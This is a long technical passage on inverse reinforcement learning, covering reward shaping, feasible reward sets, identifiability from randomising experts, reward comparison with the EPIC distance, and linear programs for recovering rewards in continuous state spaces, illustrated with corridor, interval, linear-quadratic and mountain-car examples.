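Potential shaping is less obvious. It applies to rewards $R(s,a,s')$ that may depend on the next state. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add to each step's reward the term

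$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the discounted additions are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term of the next step, so after $T$ steps the sum is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the potential $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as $T$ grows. The total addition is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

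In the corridor, suppose the potentials of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 1 and 2. Stepping from cell 1 to cell 2 earns a bonus of 0.9, stepping from cell 2 to cell 3 earns 0.8, and every further step spent in cell 3 earns −0.2. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always steps right gets a total discounted bonus of 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0. An agent that keeps bumping into the left wall gets a bonus of 0 at every step, so its total is also 0. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward is the special case in which $\Phi$ equals $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere.

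*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy whatever the transition probabilities are, and that any other added term can change the optimal policy in some MDP. An observer who wants the reward only for planning can therefore ignore rescaling and shaping in every environment.

The largest source of surplus rewards is slack in the inequalities. If a gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.4, the expert's action is still the best one. In the corridor with reward (0, 0, 1), "always right" remains optimal if only the middle entry changes, for every $R_2$ from −9 to 1. At −9, the penalty for passing through cell 2 exactly cancels the value of reaching cell 3. If only the first entry changes, the policy remains optimal for any $R_1$ up to 0.9, with no lower limit.

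Skalse and colleagues describe this freedom exactly. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state. A new reward $R'$ has the same optimal actions as the old one if, for some such choice,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal before. The numbers $\Psi(s)$ become the new values of the states, and each inferior action may fall short of them by any positive amount. Their theorem assumes that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. This excludes the zero reward, under which the expert would have to try everything.

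### What happens when the environment changes

Slack does no harm while the environment stays the same, since every reward it allows recommends what the expert already does. Now close off cell 3, so that stepping right from cell 2 leaves the agent in cell 2. Three rewards that explain the original expert equally well give three different recommendations:

| Reward | Gaps in the open corridor | Best behaviour with cell 3 closed |
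|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.9, 1.9, 1 | Anything |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.95, 1.45, 0.5 | Go right and stay in cell 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.4, 1.4, 1 | Go left and stay in cell 1 |

If the expert's reward is (0, 0.5, 1) and the observer has recovered (0.5, 0, 1), an agent that starts in cell 2 collects 0.5 when it could have collected 5. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar example to argue against the common practice of judging a learned reward by the behaviour it produces. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned that A is best and C is second. The agent correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B.

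Other changes are safe, such as adding the passage from cell 1 straight to cell 3, which served earlier as an argument for learning rewards. The original inequalities imply that cell 3 has the highest value, so taking the passage is optimal under every feasible reward $R(s)$. This includes the zero reward, under which every action is optimal. The observer therefore does not need to identify the reward before reusing it, as long as the same policy is optimal in the new environment under every feasible reward.

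With a finite state space, linear programs can check this. In the closed corridor, the best behaviour depends on the sign of $R_2 - R_1$. Over all feasible rewards with entries between −1 and 1, that difference ranges from −1.8 to 2, so the expert's behaviour does not determine which behaviour is best there. An observer who looks only at the single reward returned by the earlier program would miss this ambiguity.

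Two rewards with the same optimal policy can have different ones after a small change in the dynamics. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a 3×3 grid, Path and Cliff, that share an optimal policy as long as moves never fail. If the agent can slip, the Cliff reward makes it take the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a fall with a penalty of 4. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Cao and colleagues explain that predicting how people will act under changed rules requires knowing the rewards they actually face, because a pattern that fits their present behaviour may fail under the new rules.

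The danger is greater if the reward can depend on the next state. In the open corridor, an agent that steps right from cell 2 cannot remain there, so the expert's behaviour does not constrain the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for such rewards, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old. Their result does not apply to rewards $R(s)$, for which the corridor example is a better guide.

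The layout in which the observer watches also affects how many rewards fit. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two gridworlds with the same features arranged differently. Unlimited feedback in one yields a reward that works in both, but unlimited feedback in the other fits more rewards, some of which fail in the first. The difference comes from how many different combinations of features the available trajectories can produce.

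### What a randomising expert adds

An expert who always takes the best action reveals which action is better and never by how much. An expert who sometimes takes the other action reveals more, provided the observer knows how its choices depend on the values. In the usual model, entropy regularisation, the expert maximises its discounted rewards plus a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how evenly the expert spreads its probability over the actions. The optimal policy then has the form

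$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $Q$ and $V$ include the future bonuses. If $\tau$ is 1 and the expert steps right 73 per cent of the time, the Q-values of right and left differ by 1, because the logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. Taking logarithms and writing $Q(s,a)$ as $R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ gives

$$R(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

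Cao and colleagues prove that for any function $V$, exactly one reward has the observed policy as its optimum and $V$ as its value function. The last two terms are a shaping term with potential $-V$, so observing a randomising expert removes the slack but not the freedom to shape the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards and the policy provides $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n remain free. In the corridor, there are six rewards and three observed probabilities, which leaves three free numbers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the reward can also vary freely on events with zero probability under the expert's policy.

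#### When rewards depend only on the state

Shaping usually turns a reward that depends only on the state into one that also depends on the action. An observer who assumes the reward has the form $R(s)$ can therefore rule out most shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the observer can recover such a reward up to an added constant if and only if every non-constant potential gives an expected shaping term that differs between actions in at least one state.

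The corridor passes this test. For the shaping term not to depend on the action, the two cells reachable from each cell must have equal potentials. Cell 1 leads to cells 1 and 2, and cell 2 leads to cells 1 and 3, so all three potentials are equal. The three rewards that a deterministic expert could not separate now produce different behaviour. With $\tau = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the probabilities of stepping right are:

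| Reward | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 67% | 85% | 74% |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 71% | 83% | 66% |
| (0.5, 0, 1) | 52% | 73% | 71% |

The expert hesitates most in cell 1 when that cell has a reward of its own. The method requires the observer to know $\tau$, as Cao and colleagues assume. Doubling both the rewards and $\tau$ leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer who does not know $\tau$ cannot recover the scale of the rewards.

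#### Observing the expert twice

For rewards that may depend on the action, one environment is not enough. The Q-function mixes the immediate reward with the value of the future, and the observer needs some way to separate them. Cao and colleagues show that a second policy can do this if it comes from an expert with the same reward but a different discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ or different transition probabilities $\tilde P$. The pair of environments must be value-distinguishing. This means that if two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

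$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them must be constant. Under that condition the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant, unless no single reward fits both.

In the corridor, any second discount factor satisfies the condition, but closing off cell 3 at the same discount factor does not. If the closure blocks movement both into and out of cell 3, the two environments differ only in whether certain steps end in cell 2 or cell 3, so a potential that is equal in those two cells adds the same shaping terms in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general rule that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second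 turn the reward into the same shaped reward.

Even when the condition holds, the observer may not recover the reward accurately, because the policies have to be estimated. Cao and colleagues warn that the system of equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 in the corridor, the calculation divides by about 0.011, which magnifies errors about 90 times. With 0.9 and 0.5, it divides by 0.8, which magnifies them only 1.25 times.

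Other information can replace the second environment:

- **A deadline.** An expert with a fixed number of steps left acts differently as time runs out, and its last choices show immediate rewards with almost no future mixed in. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which this determines a reward that does not change over time, up to a constant, if the observer knows the final payoff. For an expert who starts in cell 1 of the corridor, three steps are enough.
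- **A known zero.** *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports that the reward is exactly identified if the observer knows some policy whose expected immediate reward is zero in every state. "Do nothing" might be such a policy. This supplies one equation per state for the $n$ free numbers.
- **Several environments and an optimal expert.** Cao and colleagues cite work by Amin and others, who let the observer choose the environments and recover a reward on states up to scale and an added constant, without any entropy bonus.

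The review also reports a proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments can guarantee transfer even where the reward remains partly unidentified.

### One reward, the whole set, or an average

Often the observer has only one expert in one environment and must still act. The simplest response is to use a rule to choose one reward. The margin rule with a sparsity penalty does this for deterministic experts. For randomising experts, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a least-squares reward as the target. A rule makes the answer reproducible, but the answer is correct only if the expert's reward has the form the rule favours.

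Reporting the whole feasible set avoids having to pick one reward and shows what the behaviour leaves undetermined. But the observer still needs a policy to act, and one option is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, object that this can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. It also requires a bound on the rewards, because the loss could otherwise be infinite. Bayesian IRL instead assigns a probability to each reward in the set. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noted that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs.

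Lazzati and Metelli average the rewards in a set and call the result the centroid. For a fixed policy, the value is linear in the reward, so the optimal policy for the centroid has the smallest average loss over the set. Deciding which rewards to average is difficult because the feasible set is unbounded.

Earlier work gave equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can favour some policies over others before any data arrive. The two-cell world in which the expert always moves to the other cell is an extreme case when rewards depend only on the state. Only constant rewards make that policy optimal, and they have zero area in the square of possible rewards. The policy "go to cell 2 and stay" is optimal on half of the square. Lazzati and Metelli therefore bound the values of the states and the shortfalls of the inferior actions instead of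 the rewards, which gives every deterministic policy the same volume.

With this choice the averages have closed forms, up to scale and an added constant:

| Model of the expert | Centroid reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Optimal and deterministic | 1 if the expert takes $a$ in $s$, otherwise 0 |
| Entropy-regularised | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Softmax of the optimal Q-values | $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)$ |

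The second row follows from Cao and colleagues' formula. The bounds on $V$ are symmetric around zero, so $V$ averages to zero and only the logarithm is left. The first row needs a separate entry for states that the expert never visits, where Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm gives every action a reward of $1/k$.

In the original environment, an optimal policy for the centroid is also optimal under the expert's true reward, provided the model of the expert is right. For new environments, Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10×10 grid with four moves and a "stay" action. In the second environment, each of the four moves took the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs certain cells were off limits. The centroid's policy was close to the policy whose pattern of states and actions best mimics the expert's. The main difference was that the centroid's policy gave equal weight to every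 state the expert had visited, regardless of how often. Because the simulations compared behaviours, they do not establish that the agent earns more under the expert's true reward.

The reward in the first row of the table is almost the same as the reward for doing "whatever the expert does", which fits any policy. In the corridor, it pays 1 for stepping right and 0 for stepping left. If the passage from cell 1 to cell 3 is open, an agent with this reward ignores it, because stepping right forever is worth 10 and taking the passage first is worth 9. Yet under every feasible reward that depends only on the state, the agent should take the passage. The averaging is sound, but it covers rewards that may depend on the action, and most of those don't represent a goal. An observer who believes that the expert cares about where it ends up should restrict the reward to depend only on the state before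 averaging.

### Comparing two rewards

If two methods return different numbers, the observer needs to know whether the difference matters. Subtracting one reward from the other is misleading, since (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) differ in two entries and always recommend the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore scale, constants and shaping. The calculation has two steps, and the first replaces each reward by a standard version. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for going from state $s$ to a random next state by a random action, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over the states. The standard version is

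$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\bigl(m(s') - \bar m\bigr)$$

The observer chooses one distribution over states and one over actions for all these averages, which ignore the transition probabilities. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and $m(s)$, so the subtraction cancels the change, and similar cancellations remove the rest of the shaping. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

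$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale and constants. The distance lies between 0 and 1.

With uniform distributions throughout, the EPIC distance between the corridor rewards (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) is 0. The reward (0, 0, 1) is 0.26 from both (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1). Those two are 0.50 apart, and they make opposite moves optimal when cell 3 closes. EPIC thus detects the differences that slack permits, whereas observing a deterministic expert in the open corridor cannot reveal them. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart.

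Gleave and colleagues also prove that the distance between two rewards bounds the loss from optimising one when the other is true, even under new dynamics, provided the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the resulting policies make. The bound is loose, since for two corridor rewards 0.26 apart it allows a loss of more than 100, although no policy can collect more than 10. It is useful as the distance approaches zero, because the permitted loss then approaches zero too.

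Their experiments give better evidence that moderate distances are informative. An agent in a simulated maze had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Rewards learned from numerical labels and from pairwise comparisons were at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and new policies trained on them scored about −5.5, close to the −5.2 achieved with the true reward. Two versions of adversarial IRL, a method that learns a reward and a policy together, produced rewards at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and new policies trained on those rewards scored −27 and −31. The policies that adversarial IRL had learned together with the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, so the method had learned to behave well, but its rewards could not train a new agent even in the same maze.

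EPIC can miss errors outside its coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true one except near a remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and almost zero on the expert's transitions. A mixture of the two behaviours reached the remote spot and gave a distance of 0.40. Wider coverage also has a drawback. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

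Outside benchmarks, researchers seldom have a true reward to compare with the recovered ones. They can still measure the distances between rewards recovered by different methods or with different penalties. Gleave and colleagues suggest that rewards in a large cluster are more likely to be correct, but methods that share a preference for sparse rewards may agree because of that preference.

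## An infinite state space with a known policy

The finite linear program has one unknown reward per state and one inequality per state and alternative action. If the state is a position anywhere between 0 and 1, both lists become infinite, and there is no finite transition matrix to invert. The optimality condition keeps its form, though, with expectations in place of matrix products. For every state $s$ and every action $a$ other than the expert's action $\pi(s)$:

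$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,\pi(s))}\left[V^\pi(s')\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vaidyanath's review of Ng and Russell's paper, describes three changes that turn this condition into a program that a computer can solve. Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features, check the inequalities only at a sample of states, and penalize violations instead of requiring every inequality to hold.

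### Why features keep the problem linear

With a reward $R(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i(s)$, the unknowns are the weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_d$. A linear program can find them only if the values $V^\pi$ are linear in the weights. They are, because the weights stay the same at every step and can move outside the sum over time:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i(s_t)\right] = \sum_i \alpha_i V_i^\pi(s), \qquad V_i^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_i(s_t)\right]$$

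The quantity $V_i^\pi(s)$ is the feature expectation of feature $i$, meaning the expected discounted total of that feature when the expert starts from $s$. It doesn't depend on the weights, so the observer computes it once, before solving for them. One way to estimate it is to run the known policy from $s$ in a simulator, add up the discounted feature values, and average over many runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and features no larger than 1 in magnitude, stopping each run after 66 steps changes the total by at most 0.01.

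This works only because the policy is fixed. The value of the best policy is not linear in the weights, because changing the weights can change which policy is best.

### Sampled states and a penalty for violations

Let $g_a(s)$ be the left side of the optimality condition minus the right side. This is the gap between the expert's action and action $a$, and it is now a weighted sum of known numbers:

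$$g_a(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi(s)}\left[V_i^\pi(s')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[V_i^\pi(s')\right] \right)$$

The gap must still be nonnegative at infinitely many states, so Ng and Russell drew a large finite sample $S_0$ of states and enforced the constraint only at those.

Restricting the reward to a few features creates a different difficulty, because there may be no non-zero weights that satisfy every inequality. Strict constraints would then force the program to return zero. Ng and Russell therefore let the program violate inequalities at a price:

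$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{s \in S_0} \min_{a \ne \pi(s)} p\bigl(g_a(s)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\alpha_i| \le 1, \qquad p(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ 2x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

A violation thus lowers the objective by twice as much as a positive gap of the same size raises it. The bound on the weights plays the same role as $R_{\max}$ in the finite program. Slides from Brown University present the same method, with a bound on the norm of the weights.

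Because $p(x)$ is the smaller of $x$ and $2x$, the extra variables that handled the minimum in the finite program also handle the penalty. Each sampled state has one such variable, which may not exceed $g_a(s)$ or $2g_a(s)$ for any alternative action $a$. If a violation lowered the objective by less than a gap of the same size raised it, $p(x)$ would be the larger of two linear functions and this method would fail.

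### A worked example on an interval

Suppose the state is any number from 0 to 1 and the agent can move 0.25 to the left or right, stopping at the ends. The expert always moves right, the discount factor is 0.9, and the observer samples the states 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

From 0.1 the expert visits 0.35, 0.6, 0.85 and then 1, where it stays. It spends its first two steps in the left half, so the feature expectation for "left half" is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the remaining 8.1 of the discounted total of 10 belongs to the right half. The same count for the other starting points gives the following values, where "middle" is a feature equal to 1 from 0.25 up to, but not including, 0.75:

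| Starting point | Left half | Right half | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 1.71 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 1 | 9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Each gap is the difference between two rows of this table, weighted by the $\alpha$s. The next table gives the gaps for two choices of features. The first has one feature for each half, with weights $\alpha_1$ (left) and $\alpha_2$ (right), and the second has only the middle feature, with weight $\alpha$.

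| Sampled state | Right leads to | Left leads to | Gap, two halves | Gap, middle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 | $0.9(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)$ | $0.19\alpha$ |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | $1.9(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)$ | $-0.71\alpha$ |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.35 | $\alpha_2 - \alpha_1$ | $-1.9\alpha$ |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | $-\alpha$ |

#### Features that can express the expert's goal

With one feature for each half, the gaps add up to $3.8(\alpha_2 - \alpha_1)$. The program sets $\alpha_2$ to its upper bound and $\alpha_1$ to its lower bound, giving $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = (-1, 1)$ with a score of 7.6 and no violations. The recovered reward is positive on the right half and negative on the left.

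Four sampled states, one in each quarter of the interval, are enough here because the feature expectations are constant within each quarter. The infinitely many inequalities reduce to four, so this reward makes the expert's policy optimal at every point between 0 and 1. If the features varied continuously, the inequalities at a finite sample of states would not cover every other state in this way.

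#### Features that cannot

With the middle feature alone, no non-zero weight satisfies all four inequalities. A positive weight violates the inequalities at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and a negative weight violates the inequality at 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ the score is 0.19 − 2 × 3.61 = −7.03. With $\alpha = -1$ it is 3.61 − 2 × 0.19 = 3.23, so the program returns $\alpha = -1$ despite the violation at 0.1.

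The reward now penalises the middle. That explains why the expert keeps going right from 0.3 or 0.6, but not why it enters the middle from 0.1. This violation is small compared with the score, but it changes the behaviour of any agent trained on this reward. Starting at 0.1, the expert's policy collects −1.71, while an agent that stays at the left end collects 0, so the new agent never crosses to the right.

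In this example, any penalty factor from 1 up to 19 gives the same weight as 2. Above 19, the penalty for the one violation exceeds the sum of the other three gaps, and the program returns zero, as it would with strict constraints.

#### The choice of sample

If the observer samples only the state 0.9, the program with two halves gets no information about the weights. A step either way from 0.9 ends in the right half, so the gap is zero for all weights. A solver can then return any pair of weights, including (1, −1), which would send a new agent left.

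An uneven sample can also distort the answer when the features fit badly. Suppose the observer uses the middle feature and samples extra states from the leftmost quarter but only one from each of the others. With 10 to 37 states in that quarter, the violations there outweigh everything else and the program returns zero. With more than 38, it returns +1, which violates the inequalities almost everywhere in the other three quarters. The objective sums gaps over the sample, so regions with more sampled states get more weight.

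Sampling the states that the expert visits is inefficient here, because an expert that starts at 0 spends 73 per cent of its discounted time at 0.75 or beyond, where neither action takes it out of the right half of the interval. With a known policy, the observer can also sample the rest of the interval.

### When the policy is a single number

Some continuous problems need no sampling because one equation covers every state. The standard case in control engineering has linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and Kalman posed its inverse problem in 1964. In the simplest version, the state is a number $x$, the control $u$ shifts it to $x' = x + u$, and the cost per step is $qx^2 + ru^2$, without discounting. The equivalent reward, $R(x,u) = -qx^2 - ru^2$, penalizes both distance from zero and large corrections.

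The reward has to depend on the control here. The expert below always moves to half its current position, so every position is one it chooses from some starting position. If the reward depended only on the state, every position would have to be at least as valuable as every other, and the reward would be constant.

Suppose the observer knows that the controller is $u = -0.5x$. The state halves at every step, so its square shrinks by a factor of 4. The total cost from $x$ onward is therefore $Px^2$, with

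$$P = \frac{q + 0.25r}{1 - 0.25} = \frac{q + 0.25r}{0.75}$$

For the controller to be optimal, no other first step may lower the sum $ru^2 + P(x+u)^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $ru + P(x+u) = 0$. At $u = -0.5x$ this becomes $-0.5rx + 0.5Px = 0$, so $P = r$. Substituting that into the formula for $P$ gives $q = 0.5r$, or

$$\frac{q}{r} = 0.5$$

The state $x$ has dropped out, so a single equation can replace infinitely many inequalities. The policy determines only the ratio, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change which policies are optimal.

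The expert here chooses from a continuous range of controls, so its behaviour is far more informative than a choice between left and right. Changing $q/r$ slightly would slightly change the optimal control, which removes almost all of the ambiguity that arises when many rewards fit a choice among a few actions. The assumed form of the cost also excludes shaping with a potential proportional to $x^2$, because that would add a term in $xu$.

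For a controller $u = -kx$ the same steps give $q/r = k^2/(1-k)$, valid for $k$ between 0 and 1. A controller with $k = 1.2$ overshoots zero at every step but still brings the state to rest, yet no positive $q$ and $r$ make it optimal. Near $k = 1$ the ratio is sensitive to small changes in $k$, rising from 8.1 at $k = 0.9$ to 18 at $k = 0.95$. The ratio also depends on the assumed discount factor. If the observer took $\gamma$ to be 0.9 instead of 1, the controller $u = -0.5x$ would imply a ratio of 0.61 instead of 0.5.

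### The mountain car

Ng and Russell tested the sampled program on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. Shaz-5, who re-implemented the experiment, describes the true reward as an undiscounted −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

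Ng and Russell gave the reward 26 features, all functions of position alone. Each was a Gaussian, a smooth bump centred on one point of the track, and the centres were evenly spaced. They evaluated the objective at about 5,000 sampled states. With three actions, this makes a linear program with 5,026 variables and about 20,000 inequalities, which is easy for a modern solver. The reward was defined on a continuous space, but they obtained the known policy and a model of the dynamics from a grid of 14,400 states, made by dividing position and velocity into 120 intervals each.

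According to Shaz-5, the recovered reward captures the structure of the true one, but this is a judgement from a plot. The choice of features also made success more likely. The true reward depends only on whether the car has reached the goal position, so features of velocity alone could not have represented it.

The mountain car is also an exception to the rule that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy. The rule assumes that the agent keeps collecting rewards forever, but here the run ends at the goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step before the goal would turn −1 into +1, and the best policy would be to never reach the goal. In tasks that end, the observer has to check the sign of the recovered reward as well as its shape.

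### Guarantees for continuous spaces

The sampled program guarantees nothing about the states between the samples. Later researchers proved guarantees for those states by assuming that nothing changes abruptly from one state to the next. Under that assumption, a gap that is well above zero at one state is also positive at nearby states.

#### A grid of states and unknown dynamics

Dexter and colleagues study a state that lies between −1 and 1, a finite number of actions, and an expert whose policy the observer knows completely. The observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, but can take any action in any state and see where it leads. Their method has four steps:

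1. For each action, draw $n$ states at random and sample one next state from each.
2. Use these samples to estimate the transition density as a sum of products of known basis functions, such as sines and cosines, keeping $k$ functions for the current state and $k$ for the next. This gives a $k \times k$ matrix of coefficients for each action.
3. Lay a grid over the interval so that every state is within a distance $c$ of a grid point.
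4. Find the reward with the smallest total absolute weight for which every gap is at least 1 at every grid point.

The final step is the continuous counterpart of the program by Komanduru and Honorio that imposes a minimum gap instead of using a penalty weight. Two numbers describe how hard a problem is. The first, $\beta$, is the smallest gap in the interval under the best reward whose weights have absolute values that sum to 1. The second, $\rho$, limits how fast the gaps can change with the state under any such reward. The grid must be fine enough that $c\rho < \beta$. For example, with $\beta = 0.038$ and $c = 0.05$, $\rho$ must be below 0.76.

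The theorem also limits the size of the coefficient matrices. If $\Delta$ bounds the sum of absolute values in each row, $\gamma\Delta$ must be below 0.5. Provided $k$ is large enough to make the neglected part of the series small, the method returns a correct reward with probability at least $1 - \delta$ from

$$n \ge \max\left\{32,\; \frac{512}{(\beta - c\rho)^2\left(\frac12 - \gamma\Delta\right)^4}\right\} k^2 \log\frac{2k^2|A|}{\delta}$$

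samples per action, where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

The condition on $\gamma\Delta$ is restrictive. Transition probabilities add up to 1, so in a properly scaled basis that includes the constant function, one row of the matrix has an absolute sum of exactly 1. $\Delta$ is then at least 1, so the guarantee covers only discount factors below 0.5, where experts give very little weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead. Even within that range the bound is large. With $\gamma\Delta = 0.3$, $\beta - c\rho = 0.02$, ten basis functions, three actions and 95 per cent confidence, it is about 750 billion samples per action.

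Experiments suggest that the method works more widely than the proof guarantees. Dexter and colleagues generated random problems with polynomial transition densities, three actions and $\gamma = 0.7$, and counted a reward as correct if every gap was positive at 100 test points. They repeated this 320 times for each setting. The logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ was the observed failure rate, rose linearly with $n/k^2$, as the theory predicts, even though $\Delta$ was 1.45, so $\gamma\Delta$ was about 1.02 and the theorem did not apply. Problems with a small $\beta$ needed many more samples.

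The grid becomes hard to use in several dimensions because of its size. With forty points along each dimension, a four-dimensional grid has 2.56 million points. Dexter and colleagues avoid this growth when the state splits into parts that evolve independently under each action. The observer can then solve a small problem for each part and add up the rewards. The mountain car's state doesn't split this way, because the car's velocity determines how its position changes.

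#### Random states and continuous actions

Kamoutsi and colleagues allow several dimensions and continuous actions, and their expert may randomise or take its past into account. They require the expert to be optimal on average over a distribution of starting states, whereas Dexter and colleagues require it in every state. They also avoid computing feature expectations for each sampled state. Instead, their program looks for a reward $R$ and a candidate value function $u$ at the same time, each as a weighted sum of known functions. Translated from costs into rewards, it minimises a slack $\varepsilon$ subject to

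$$u(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')] - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every sampled pair } (s,a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[u(s_0)] \le V_R^\pi + \varepsilon$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $V_R^\pi$ is what the expert collects under $R$ on average from the start. If the first condition holds for all pairs, no policy can earn much more than $u$ allows. The second condition means that the expert earns nearly that much. Together they imply that the expert is within $\varepsilon(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ of the best possible return. That is $11\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $101\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$, so a distant horizon makes the same slack much less reassuring.

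A further constraint excludes constant rewards by requiring the difference $u(s) - R(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')]$, which measures how far each action falls short of $u(s)$, to integrate to 1 over all states and actions. It does not exclude shaping, because adding a shaping term to $R$ and adjusting $u$ to match leaves the difference unchanged.

The guarantee for a random sample starts from a general result on randomly sampled constraints, which limits how much of the space can violate them. With 12 features in total, about 2,400 random pairs are enough for 99 per cent confidence that violations cover at most 1 per cent of the space. If the features are smooth, the violations cannot be large either, because each point in a small violating region lies close to a point where the constraint holds. This second step does not apply to the interval example, whose step-shaped features are not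 smooth.

Kamoutsi and colleagues note that the number of samples the second stage needs grows exponentially with the total number of state and action dimensions. Halving the permitted violation takes roughly 4 times as many samples with one state variable and one action variable, and about 16,000 times as many for a robot arm with seven joint positions and seven motor commands. They suggest drawing samples from the states and actions that the expert visits, which might scale better, but leave this to future research. One risk is that most of these samples would carry no information, as in the interval example.

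The program was tested on a linear-quadratic problem with random noise, $\gamma = 0.99$, and both state and control confined to the range from −10 to 10. The true cost was $x^2 + a^2$, and the program could choose among nine products of powers of $x$ and $a$, including $x^2$ and $a^2$. Over 1,000 independent runs, the share of recovered costs that met the guarantee rose with the sample size, and far fewer samples were needed than the theory requires. Part of that difference comes from a simplified formula for the theoretical count. For 12 features, a 1 per cent limit and 99 per cent confidence, the simplified formula gives about 14,700 samples, while the exact one gives 2,400.

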